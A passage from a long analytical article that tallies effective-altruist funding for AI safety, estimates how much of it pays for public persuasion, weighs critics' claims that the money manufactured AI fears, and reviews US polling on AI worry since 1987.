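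The big jump is from there to the $168 million that Coefficient Giving now reports. Most of the difference is probably field-building, which Open Philanthropy filed outside its AI category. For example, its database lists two grants under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building": $739,105 to the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre, and $1,037,061 to ARENA, which trains engineers for alignment research. Anyone who selects only the AI category will miss both grants, though both are plainly for AI safety.

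If Coefficient means the same thing by "technical" in both of its 2024 figures, technical research would account for $50 million of the $168 million, leaving $118 million for field-building and security. Far more of that probably went to field-building than to security, since Berger wrote that nobody on his staff had been clearly responsible for AI security in recent years.

Coefficient's total of $168 million is $104 million more than the public database shows, and donors whose grants the database omits can explain only part of the gap. If those donors funded 15% of the AI work, as they did across all causes, they would account for about $25 million. Their real share was probably smaller, because the largest joint project with other donors that year was a fund for lead poisoning. That leaves roughly $80 million or more, made up of field-building and security grants filed under other headings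 and any grants that Coefficient didn't publish. This remainder would be larger if the $168 million excludes policy work, as it may. Public records don't allow a more detailed breakdown.

### $336 million in all

McAleese also puts Open Philanthropy's total AI safety spending since its founding at $336 million, about 12% of the $2.8 billion it had donated to all causes. That total looks far too low compared with $168 million for a single year.

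Much of the disagreement comes from the dates the totals cover. McAleese updated his post in January 2025, but the passage giving $336 million treats 2023 as the latest full year and seems to be left over from an earlier version. A January 2024 edition of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* already included the 2023 data. Campos and Schiff give nearly the same sum, $330 million by 2023. This helps to date McAleese's figure but is only weak evidence that the amount is right, since their figure also comes from Open Philanthropy's published material. Adding the $63.6 million for 2024 brings the total to about $400 million.

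The rest of the difference comes from scope. If McAleese used the database's AI category, as seems likely, his total leaves out most of the training programmes and other field-building that Coefficient now includes. A few large grants also dominate his total. The average AI safety grant was $1.67 million, but the median, the grant in the middle of the list, was only $257,000. The OpenAI grant alone would make up 9% of the total, so the decision whether to count one disputed grant can change the total more than a hundred small grants do.

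For 2025, Manifund counted $409 million in public grants, which its July bulletin rounded to $400 million. That is $58 million more than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million. But about $85 million of Manifund's total comes from Coefficient's broader catastrophic-risk fund, and without that money the total would be about $27 million below Coefficient's. Outsiders can't determine the true number because they can't tell how much of the $85 million went to AI, though some surely did, and because Coefficient made other AI grants that it didn't publish.

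### How half a billion dollars became more than a billion

In December 2023 Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt that EA organisations had put half a billion dollars into the "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem since 2014. She named Open Philanthropy as the main source, followed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. She didn't itemise the sum, but her list of excluded topics matches McAleese's almost word for word, and his figures come close to her total.

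McAleese counts $336 million from Open Philanthropy, $53 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $32 million from FTX and about $10 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, for a total of $431 million. He also lists about $40 million in large cryptocurrency gifts to two non-profits, which raises the total to $471 million. "Half a billion" is a fair rounding of that, but it leaves out what McAleese's count leaves out, including field-building.

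The later figure adds the $665 million in cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin gave to the Future of Life Institute. In a post on X (preserved in a bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*), Weiss-Blatt noted that two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left this gift out. Including it, she put the totals at about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, and concluded that the real figure was "over $1 Billion". She didn't explain in the post how the $883 million was calculated. In November, Fortune (2025) reported the total as more than $1 billion, after Trump's AI adviser David Sacks cited her research.

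She was right that Buterin's gift was missing. Leaving it out had already caused an error in her 2023 article, which said that Elon Musk had supplied nearly 90% of the institute's funds. Musk's known gift was $10 million, which would be about 3% of the total even if Buterin's tokens sold for less than half their nominal value.

But $665 million was the market value of the tokens, not the proceeds from selling them. One reader of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* guessed that the institute might get $300 million from them and spend it over ten years. Adding that amount would raise Weiss-Blatt's total from half a billion to only $800 million. According to Longterm Wiki, the institute has turned part of the gift into an endowment, so much of the money may still be unspent. It is also debatable whether Buterin counts as an EA-linked donor, and without his gift the total is again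 half a billion.

Fortune also reports that she considers Moskovitz's organisation by far the largest donor, but in the sum that first took her total past $1 billion, Buterin's gift is about twice as large as everything from Open Philanthropy.

More recent grants make "more than $1 billion" a reasonable description of what EA-linked donors had committed to AI safety by the end of 2025, although Weiss-Blatt first reached that figure by a much weaker method. Coefficient's own figures for 2024 and 2025 bring its total since founding to about $855 million, more than the nominal value of Buterin's gift. The Survival and Flourishing Fund adds at least $96 million, and Longview Philanthropy adds about $90 million for those two years. Without any of Buterin's money, the three totals add up to about $1.04 billion. This sum is rough because it combines counts with different scopes, and some of the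 money that Longview directed may also appear in other funders' totals. It also leaves out most of the field-building before 2024, which would increase it.

### What to ask about a headline total

- Which years does it cover, and has anyone updated the number since?
- Does it count money that donors promised, money they paid or money that recipients spent?
- Does it cover AI safety alone, or everything the donors support?
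- Does it include field-building and policy, or only technical research?
- Who counts as an EA-linked donor, and how far does the total fall without the borderline cases?
- Did the compiler subtract money that one funder passed to another?
- Does one item, such as a cryptocurrency gift or a grant to an AI company, make up a large part of the sum?
- Which private grants and political gifts could the compiler not have seen?

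## What is the money spent on, and how much of it goes to persuading the public?

Most of the money pays for research, policy work and training. Grants explicitly for media or marketing make up at least 0.9% of the 2025 grants that Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute have published. The share rises to about a quarter if we allow generously for policy groups and training programmes that also speak in public. No public database records which audience a grant is meant to reach, so a more exact figure isn't possible.

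### What the grants buy

Technical research receives both the largest grants and some of the smallest. The largest so far is Resolution's $160 million. A more typical grant is the $2 million over two years that Open Philanthropy gave to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

Testing measures what an AI model can do, especially anything dangerous, and it can be cheap. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy listed $680,000 for the computer scientist Daniel Kang to work on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. It also listed $37,000 for SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, to improve a benchmark.

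In computer security, the University of Oxford received $264,666 over two years for a project on protecting AI systems from cyber theft. The University of Illinois received $615,000 to study zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let a company prove something about its model to an auditor without revealing the model.

Policy research covers the rules that governments and companies might adopt. One of the larger grants is $11.5 million over two years for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on standards, international agreements and the governance of computing power. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* preserves the funder's description of the grant. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative received $5.4 million.

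Research on AI trends is close to policy research, since officials use much of it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $3.6 million for such research. Open Philanthropy's list shows $4.1 million in general support for Epoch AI in 2025, but Epoch AI's *Funders* shows $8.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2025. Open Philanthropy may have enlarged the grant after it published the lower figure.

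Field-building grants also vary widely in size. BlueDot Impact received $25.6 million over three years from Coefficient in 2025, according to Manifund. ML4Good received $140,382 for its bootcamps. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 grants* include support for the Talos Fellowship, which helps people start careers in European AI policy.

Journalism and video grants are fewer. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave $1 million to HITRECORD, actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company. *AI Narrative Project* (2026) describes another $250,000 that the institute recommended for a project to "engage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media". Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation* describes an older two-year contract worth about $2.6 million with the popular YouTube channel. Donors also pay for the Tarbell fellowship, which trains journalists to cover AI.

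Global Shield received $2.3 million for public advocacy (campaigning for a policy) on global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety, which combines advocacy with research and field-building, an "exit grant" of $1,866,559 at some point after a grant in April 2023. An exit grant gives an organisation time to find other donors, in this case about a year.

Many organisations fit several of these descriptions. FAR AI is best known as a technical research group. It secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* (2025) lists a $6.65 million grant, awarded in April 2025, for two years of events, outreach and other field-building. If the $30 million includes this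 grant, as the dates suggest, about a fifth of the new money was for field-building rather than research.

### Which grants count as persuading the public?

The low figure in the estimate below includes only grants whose stated purpose is to reach the general public through media, marketing or a campaign. It excludes work aimed at officials, researchers or people already taking a course, even if that work is meant to persuade them.

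This rule leaves out some grants that donors call advocacy. Good Ancestors, for example, can argue for policy measures in meetings with Australian ministers and their staff without the public hearing about it. Critics may still object to donors paying for this work, but it can't explain much of the public's worry about AI.

Marketing for careers is harder to classify. Open Philanthropy gave 80,000 Hours $2.7 million for marketing in 2025. 80,000 Hours mainly aims to get people to change jobs, so this isn't a campaign for a law. But its advertising reaches many people who will never work on AI safety, and some of them will come away more worried about AI. The low figure includes the $2.7 million.

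The databases can't settle such cases. Manifund's Trace sorts grants by cause, and its compilers warn that AI assigned most of the labels and may have made mistakes. Even perfect cause labels would put a laboratory's salaries and a television advert about extinction under the same heading. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists each grant's purpose but not how much of the money will go to public communication.

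*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* gives a minimum and a maximum for each cause, which is a reasonable way to handle mixed organisations. The minimum counts only organisations that clearly work on the cause, and the maximum adds the full grants of those that may do so. For AI the two figures were close, at $28.2 million and $30.6 million, because it is usually obvious whether a group works on AI. The same method gives a much wider range for public communication, since almost any think tank publishes articles and gives interviews.

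### A low figure and a high one

Coefficient's two main catastrophic-risk funds list $409.3 million in grants for 2025, including some that aren't for AI. The Future of Life Institute lists another $7.1 million. The marketing grant to 80,000 Hours and the HITRECORD grant come to $3.7 million, or 0.9% of the combined $416 million.

That figure is a minimum because it counts only two grants. It leaves out the Tarbell fellowship, most payments to online creators, and money that never appears on a public list. For example, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that his blog exists because anonymous donors gave him "generous, essentially unconditional" support to be a public intellectual, and that they never try to influence what he writes. The figure also excludes the Future of Life Institute's spending on its own campaigns, because a list of grants shows only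 what the institute gives to others.

The best available evidence for the high figure is a run of 24 grants, totaling $27.9 million, from around the start of 2025 on Open Philanthropy's AI list. The table sorts each grant by its title and, where the title is vague, by what the recipient mainly does.

| Purpose | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Policy research | 10.3 | 37% |
| Research on AI trends | 7.7 | 28% |
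| Technical research | 3.3 | 12% |
| Advocacy, mostly to governments | 2.9 | 10% |
| Field-building | 2.3 | 8% |
| Testing | 0.8 | 3% |
| Computer security | 0.6 | 2% |
| Journalism, video and public marketing | 0 | 0% |

Policy research, trends research, advocacy and field-building together make up 83% of this money. That is the maximum share that could be counted as spending on communication, since it includes every dollar given to a group that might speak in public. It is far too high an estimate, because it would count the salary of an Oxford researcher who writes for civil servants as publicity.

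80,000 Hours provides a better ceiling on what such groups could plausibly spend on reaching the public, because it advertises more than most of them. It received $15.95 million in four grants from October 2023 to 2025, of which $5.1 million (32%) was specifically for marketing. If every group in the four categories spent 32% of its money on reaching the public, the communication share would be about 27% (0.32 × 83%).

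The true figure could be higher, because 80,000 Hours also makes podcasts and videos, which its general support can pay for. But a think tank probably spends much less on publicity than a careers service that has to attract applicants. If the groups in the table spend an average of a tenth of their grants on publicity, which is only a guess, the share is about 8%. They would have to spend 60% of their grants on it for persuasion to be the main use of the money.

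The 24 grants are also a small sample. They average $1.2 million each, compared with $1.7 million for all 2025 grants from Coefficient's main AI fund, so they leave out some of the biggest. Technical research could be a larger share of the full year's grant money. But the sample also leaves out grants from the separate capacity-building category, such as the 80,000 Hours marketing grants and the $1.6 million that Open Philanthropy gave the London Initiative for Safe AI in 2025.

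Coefficient's 2024 totals provide a rough check because they include field-building. Technical research received about $50 million of the $168 million, leaving 70% for everything else. Applying the same 32% to that remainder gives a ceiling of 22% of the total, close to the first estimate.

For Coefficient, the public share is probably between about 1% and 25%, and more likely in the lower half of that range. There is no comparable estimate for the other donors, some of whom are keener on public campaigns. Even a share of 8% in 2026 would mean that Coefficient alone was spending about $80 million on reaching the public.

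### Quiet work or public campaigns?

Luke Muehlhauser, who has worked on AI policy grants at Coefficient for years, argues that most concrete progress on the worst risks has come from dozens of people who worked for years mostly behind the scenes. He speaks for himself rather than for his employer. His examples include government AI safety institutes, the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies' own safety policies, and export controls on chips. He thinks public argument may be necessary but is only a small part of the work.

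This isn't because he thinks the danger is small. Since 2010 he has thought, from his own reading of the arguments, that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose nearly all power over their future. He is less sure when he takes other people's views into account. He considers a lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, and he wants people who expect catastrophe to make their case "loudly and repeatedly". But he doubts that argument alone can achieve much while the evidence is so unclear and AI failures have caused so few deaths.

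Muehlhauser's examples only partly support him. Officials and experts did much of the work on them in private, but it is hard to know whether governments would have acted without public attention to AI. He also says that many of the people involved had been influenced years earlier by writing on AI risk. Persuasion can therefore matter a good deal to quiet policy work even if little money is spent on it.

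Coefficient's grants fit his preference only loosely. It paid for the Kurzgesagt videos and the 80,000 Hours marketing, and it invites proposals for media projects as part of its field-building programme. Its description of the exit grant to the Center for AI Safety gives no reason for ending support, so the grant may not reflect a decision to stop paying for public advocacy.

Coefficient's grantmaking also depends on what its donors will fund. Good Ventures told Coefficient that it did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Muehlhauser says Coefficient recommends such projects to other donors instead, and that good proposals are scarcer than money, with millions of dollars available for them. One critic replied that other donors turn down many of the grants Coefficient suggests, which gives founders a reason not to work with the political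 right. Both could be true, because people may not develop proposals that they expect the largest donor to refuse.

Jaan Tallinn is much more direct about wanting to restrict AI. Manifund lists his published priorities, which include speed limits on AI development, certification of data centres, liability laws, committees that can veto projects, and off-switches. He also wants to fund positive uses of AI, such as healthcare tools. A donor can pursue such restrictions through lobbying or technical work as well as public campaigns.

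Mowshowitz was one of the recommenders who advised Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2025. He put the highest value on unconventional technical research and on groups that influence the policies of governments and AI companies. He gave training programmes low priority because he expected other donors to pay for them, which was reasonable given that Coefficient had just given BlueDot $25.6 million.

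The company that runs SFF's grant process says it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse", or to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommended grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth because of public statements it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received a smaller grant.

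The company also asked a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose likely benefits and harms were disputed. The panel includes the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, so organisations that the donors fund helped to judge which projects might do more harm than good.

The contrast between Tallinn and Moskovitz is less clear now that both give through SFF and Lightcone Commons. Lightcone's fifteen evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone and who want an international ban on building it. The fund had not published its grants by the start of November 2026, so it is too early to say whether their views will lead to more money for campaigns.

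The Future of Life Institute is the most willing of these donors to campaign in public. It organised the 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause for six months, and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. It also pays online creators, and since September 2026 the programme has prioritised content about loss of control, growing harms from AI and the industry's "race-to-replace" people.

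But media is a small part of the institute's grants. The two largest in 2025 were $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and $1.95 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The $1 million media grant to HITRECORD was 14% of the total. The institute does much of its campaigning itself, so its tax returns and accounts are a better guide than its grant list to what it spends on persuasion.

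## What exactly do critics say the money does?

Some critics, now including Trump administration officials, say EA donors paid for a campaign to frighten the public and win strict regulation of AI. Others, mostly on the left, say talk of extinction helps AI companies by drawing attention away from the harm their products do now. Each accusation combines several causal claims, and a list of grants can't prove any of them.

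### A movement built from the top down

Nirit Weiss-Blatt has made the most detailed case. Writing for Techdirt at the end of 2023, she traced much of that year's alarm about AI to two open letters, the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause and a statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. She reports that Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the center's funds. Both letters got heavy press coverage, opinion pages ran many predictions of doom, and campaigners were soon addressing American senators and the House of Lords. She concluded that EA-backed worry about extinction "took over the AI industry, AI media coverage, and AI regulation".

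A year later, in Techdirt's *2024*, she went further and described a "top-down movement" that a few EA billionaires pay for. She counted hundreds of organisations and $1.6 billion, a total that includes Buterin's gift at its full nominal value. She also listed grants to two YouTube channels, $7.5 million to Kurzgesagt and $4.3 million to Rational Animations. Rational Animations had discussed with Open Philanthropy how a video works better if viewers can easily fall into an "intellectual rabbit hole". In her account, campaigners scare people, the fear builds support for strict rules, and the officials who listened come to regret it.

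Weiss-Blatt makes a good case that a few donors paid for many of these groups. Her case that their money caused the alarm is weaker, partly because her own history of the alarm includes causes that no EA donor paid for. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A few months later, a New York Times columnist described a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and Microsoft's chief technology officer called the column one of the most-read stories in the paper's history. News outlets then competed to print the most outlandish claims. She also writes that the panic peaked and fell in 2024, so that year's grants evidently weren't enough to sustain it.

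In November 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, gave the accusation its best-known name, the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks argued that American distrust of AI isn't organic and that "propaganda money" has reshaped the debate. Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's research and a poll in which Chinese respondents were far more positive about AI than Americans.

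Sacks, however, is explaining what ordinary people think, while Weiss-Blatt writes mostly about journalists, officials and the industry. In a newsletter post included in Reletter's *AI PANIC* listing, she writes that years of "human extinction" narratives "failed to resonate with the public". If she is right, Sacks needs another explanation for why Americans distrust AI. Her more recent complaints are about editorial judgement. In an April 2026 essay, excerpted in *nirit.weiss-blatt's Techdirt Profile*, she objects that a documentary treated Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as equally credible.

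Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and sees enormous potential in the technology. It added that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. The statement addresses the charge that the funder is hostile to technology, but not whether its grants changed anyone's views.

Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a prominent newsletter on EA, addressed the question more directly. He said that most people's worries about AI are cheating, bias and job loss, which "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". If so, it's hard to see how the billionaires caused those fears. But his argument has a gap, because a video about extinction could make someone uneasy about AI in general, and that person might then mention jobs to a pollster.

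Adelstein also argued that wealthy people's belief in a risk is no reason to doubt the risk. That is true, but whether AI is dangerous is a separate question from whether donors shaped the debate, since they could have paid to draw attention to a real danger.

### The administration takes up the charge

The accusation became government messaging in September 2026, after Dario Amodei and other AI executives called for slower development. Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Its under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Scribner reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) that Sacks repeated his charge the same week. The posts were part of a wider effort, which Gold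 describes in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (2026) as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

Two of these statements go beyond insult and allege that someone is directing the warnings. Trump wrote that those who warn about AI work for others who do not have America's interests in mind, and that people would soon find this out. In a Fox appearance that Mother Jones quotes, Michael pointed to the movement's spending in Washington and said there was "no doubt this is a coordinated campaign to scare people". Neither man offered evidence of instructions or a plan.

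A memo against EA began circulating in the White House later that month. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that its author is a Trump political adviser who does not work at the White House, so calling it a "White House memo" overstates its official standing. The adviser writes that EA puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and lists abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds among the movement's concerns, but does not tie any of them to Amodei.

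The published extracts contain only one line about EA's effect on the AI debate, the charge that it "built the AI-doom pipeline". The support is mostly a set of relationships that the adviser calls "The Anthropic knot". The adviser describes Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, as builders of the EA network, and Daniela is married to Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former head. These ties are real. They show how ideas and people could have moved between the funder and the company, but they don't show that this changed what the public or the government thought.

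The press coverage that followed was mostly about what kind of people effective altruists are. The New York Post described a "group of woke elitists", then ran a story about the love life of Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author. Fox News and The Free Press also published warnings about the movement. According to Khaleej Times, by November the Post had called EA a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller had called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel".

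Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, made a more serious objection, which Yáñez-Richards reported for the news agency EFE. He compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, saying that in both a small group claims special knowledge of the future and restricts everyone else for their own good. His objection is about who gets to decide, so it would matter even if donors had not changed any voter's mind.

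Peter Singer replied to the administration in a Project Syndicate column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. He says the memo's author digs up his most controversial views on unrelated subjects without showing that they influenced EA. He also says he has never expected an AI apocalypse and has often criticised people in EA for paying too much attention to extinction. He cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identify with EA, in which 61% would put the movement's resources towards present suffering and 35% towards long-term causes, which then included AI safety.

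The survey is a good answer to anyone who thinks EA is a movement about AI, but not to Sacks, because his complaint is about a few donors whose money the members don't control. Singer also mentions an Ipsos poll in which 66% of American adults agreed that AI development should slow down. Sacks could accept that number and still say that donors paid to create that opinion.

### The criticism from the left

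The left's argument is mainly about attention. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make an academic version of it in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). They argue that the race to build human-level AI grew out of a family of ideologies that includes EA, and that people in the race use the language of safety to escape responsibility for harm to marginalised groups.

AlgorithmWatch (2025), a European organisation that studies automated decision-making, argues that talking about extinction appeals to powerful people because the subject looks neutral, since almost everyone agrees that humanity should survive. Discrimination by an algorithm is harder to quantify, and dealing with it means taking sides between groups with different interests, which officials can avoid by talking about extinction instead.

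Kayser-Bril (2026), the organisation's head of journalism, turns this into an accusation against the companies in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. He argues that AI executives fight regulation by pointing to enormous future harm, whereas tobacco firms asked for more research on present harm. His best evidence is a change in official language. Neither a US government document from 2016 nor a European Commission one from 2021 listed societal collapse among AI's risks, but in September 2023 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction. She praised the companies' voluntary rules moments later, and within months, he says, she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

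The change in language is evidence that extinction reached the top of the EU's agenda, but it doesn't show that executives planned the extinction story as a distraction. Kayser-Bril says only that they probably saw how well the story worked and pushed ahead. ChatGPT also came out between the documents he compares, which gave officials a reason to reconsider what AI might do.

Another version of the argument is that fear attracts investors. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Amodei published a long essay on AI's dangers. A deal that size almost certainly takes longer than 17 days to arrange, so the essay is unlikely to have caused it. The broader argument is stronger, because a technology that could end civilisation also sounds worth owning, and a founder's warning can help to sell shares even if the founder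 fully believes it.

Kayser-Bril and The New Republic are writing about what companies say for themselves, so they aren't yet criticising EA money. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) does criticise it, arguing that the network's grants produce policies that favour Silicon Valley. One example is the RAND Corporation, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, to be spent at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. That September, Matheny joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors. This is a clear potential conflict of interest, but a critic would still need to find advice from RAND that favoured Anthropic.

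The New Republic complained instead, in October 2026, that EA gives billionaires a moral excuse for getting rich. This has little to do with whether their grants changed the debate about AI, though it may be a fair criticism of the donors.

### Does extinction talk hurt AI companies or help them?

The two camps contradict each other. Sacks thinks the money buys regulation that would handicap American companies against foreign rivals, while Kayser-Bril thinks extinction talk helps companies avoid regulation. They even disagree about the same law. Weiss-Blatt writes that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute got the EU to bring general-purpose AI systems under the AI Act, which made it stricter. Kayser-Bril treats extinction warnings as a reason the EU weakened the act. Campaigners could have added one rule and distracted officials from others, but they can't have made the law both stricter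 and weaker overall.

For years, most of the industry's leaders played down the fear of extinction, which is evidence against the claim that this fear benefits the whole industry. When asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, because he feared how lawmakers would interpret them. Curi and Caputo report that Nadella and Nvidia's Jensen Huang are now promoting a more positive message to counter a popular backlash.

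The left's argument fits a few specialist AI companies better. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said that AI could cause extinction. Even there, the evidence is mixed. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when OpenAI was much larger, he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and in 2026 he joined the calls to slow down. Alarming talk may have helped a young company get noticed, then become a liability once governments were listening.

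Michael says the campaign to scare people benefits "some of these incumbents", which seems to conflict with the rest of his charge but is possible. A costly licensing system would burden every company, but it might drive out small rivals that couldn't afford it, so a large company could gain overall. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, is a useful test because EA-backed groups supported it. Start-ups fought it, as expected under this theory, but so did Google, OpenAI and Meta, which evidently didn't expect to gain from it.

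### Why a grant doesn't prove an effect

For a grant to change public debate, the group that receives it has to produce something it would not have produced otherwise, an audience has to notice that work, and some of that audience has to change their minds or act differently. Proof of funding shows only that the group received the money.

If Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funds, the center's letter might not have existed without that money. The letter's press coverage is harder to attribute to the funding, because it depended heavily on who signed, and the signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. To show that the funder caused the coverage, a critic would have to argue that nobody else would have collected those signatures.

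The same problem arises with paid media. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, a campaign group, sponsored a science video that got 1.8 million views, while the videos on its own channel got just over 8,000 in total across 2025 and 2026. The payment clearly bought an audience, but the view count doesn't show how many people were more worried afterwards, or for how long.

Causation can also run the other way, as donors look for people who are already worried and pay them to continue. Yudkowsky, for example, was warning about superintelligent AI years before Open Philanthropy existed. Rapid progress in AI can also increase both funding and worry, because donors give more when they think the danger is closer and the public worries more when it sees what the systems can do. Funding and worry would then rise together even if the grants had no effect on opinion.

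Attention doesn't closely follow the money either. Fortune (2026) compares three researchers who resigned from AI companies with public warnings. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days, even though Coefficient's AI safety commitments had more than doubled since Leike's post. Seven months later, Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic passed 100 million within days. Three posts with views counted over different periods are limited evidence, but differences that large suggest that timing and the news matter a great deal.

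### Four claims that evidence can test

The accusations reduce to four claims, which could be true or false independently of one another.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The money created public concern | Worry that appears only after funded messages reach people and concerns the dangers in those messages | Worry that is older than the money, or equally strong among people the messages never reached |
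| The money amplified concern | Experiments in which people who see funded material become more worried and stay that way | Little change, or change that soon fades |
| The money set the agenda of media and officials | Drafts, sources or staff records that trace a story or a policy to funded work | The same coverage or policy in places where funded groups were absent |
| The money co-ordinated a campaign | Instructions, shared scripts, or payments that depend on the message | Funded groups that choose their own timing and openly disagree |

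The claim that public concern is manufactured has a strong form, that donors' money created the worry, and a weak form, that it amplified the worry. Sacks needs something close to the strong form to say that American distrust isn't organic. The weak form is much easier to believe, since donors have paid for videos that millions of people watched, and it would be surprising if nobody became more worried. It is more useful to ask how large the effect was, including the effect on salience, which is how important people think AI is compared with other issues. If the money raised the share of people who are worried by one percentage point, it would have amplified concern but would explain very little of it.

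The money is most likely to have had a large effect on agenda-setting, because most of the effort went there. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Some sympathisers agree that this worked. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher attending an EA conference in October 2026, told AFP that without the movement's pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". People inside a movement have reason to exaggerate its success, so claims like his should be checked against documents.

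Claims of co-ordination need the most direct evidence. Groups with the same donor will often use the same phrases because the donor chose people who already agreed. Ordinary advocacy coalitions on climate or gun rights also plan together, so a joint letter or a shared mailing list proves little. The serious charge is that donors or their grantees secretly directed people who appeared to be speaking for themselves. Messages or contracts could prove that, but funding links alone could not. Michael makes roughly this charge, and The Stanford Review makes a similar one about the 2026 slowdown.

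## Does the money explain what the public thinks about AI?

EA-linked money probably explains only a small part of what Americans think about AI. About four in ten expected AI to do more harm than good in both 1987 and January 2023. Concern jumped in the months after ChatGPT came out, then hardly moved for three years while the largest funder's spending on AI grew quickly. Donors may well have made some people more afraid of extinction, but that fear was common before they made most of their grants.

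### Worry before the grants

In 1987 the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether AI would do society more good than harm. Of those polled, 39% expected more harm and 20% expected more good. Monmouth University (2023) asked 805 adults the same question by phone in January 2023. The share expecting more harm was similar, at 41%, but the share expecting more good had fallen to 9%, mainly because many more people expected equal amounts of both.

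Monmouth University had also polled 1,005 adults in spring 2015, when Open Philanthropy was only starting to fund AI safety. In that poll, 72% thought machines that think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, and 44% were very or somewhat worried that such machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Almost half the public had this fear before donors made most of their grants, so the donors can't have created it.

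Hollywood is a more likely source of the public's views on AI than effective altruism's money. When the Associated Press interviewed a Minnesota truck driver about AI in October 2026, he brought up the 1984 film *Terminator*. His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

By January 2023, the share of people worried that AI could threaten human existence had risen from 44% to 55%, and the share who were very worried had risen from 16% to 25%. Worry about jobs had hardly changed, at 73%. This is the best polling evidence that the money mattered, because donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety between the two polls, and the fear that grew was the one they cared about. But ChatGPT could also explain the rise. It had come out two months before the second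 poll, and 60% of people had heard of it or something similar. The two big open letters on AI risk came later in 2023, so they can't explain the rise.

Monmouth found no real difference in worry between people who followed AI news and people who didn't, in either 2015 or 2023. If the news had spread the fear, people who followed it should have been more worried. This evidence is only moderately strong, because university graduates in 2015 followed AI more closely than others and were much less worried about extinction, which could hide an effect of the news. Still, in 2023 adults under 35 were more likely than the average American to have heard a lot about AI, and they were the age group least worried about its threat to human existence.

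### Concern since ChatGPT

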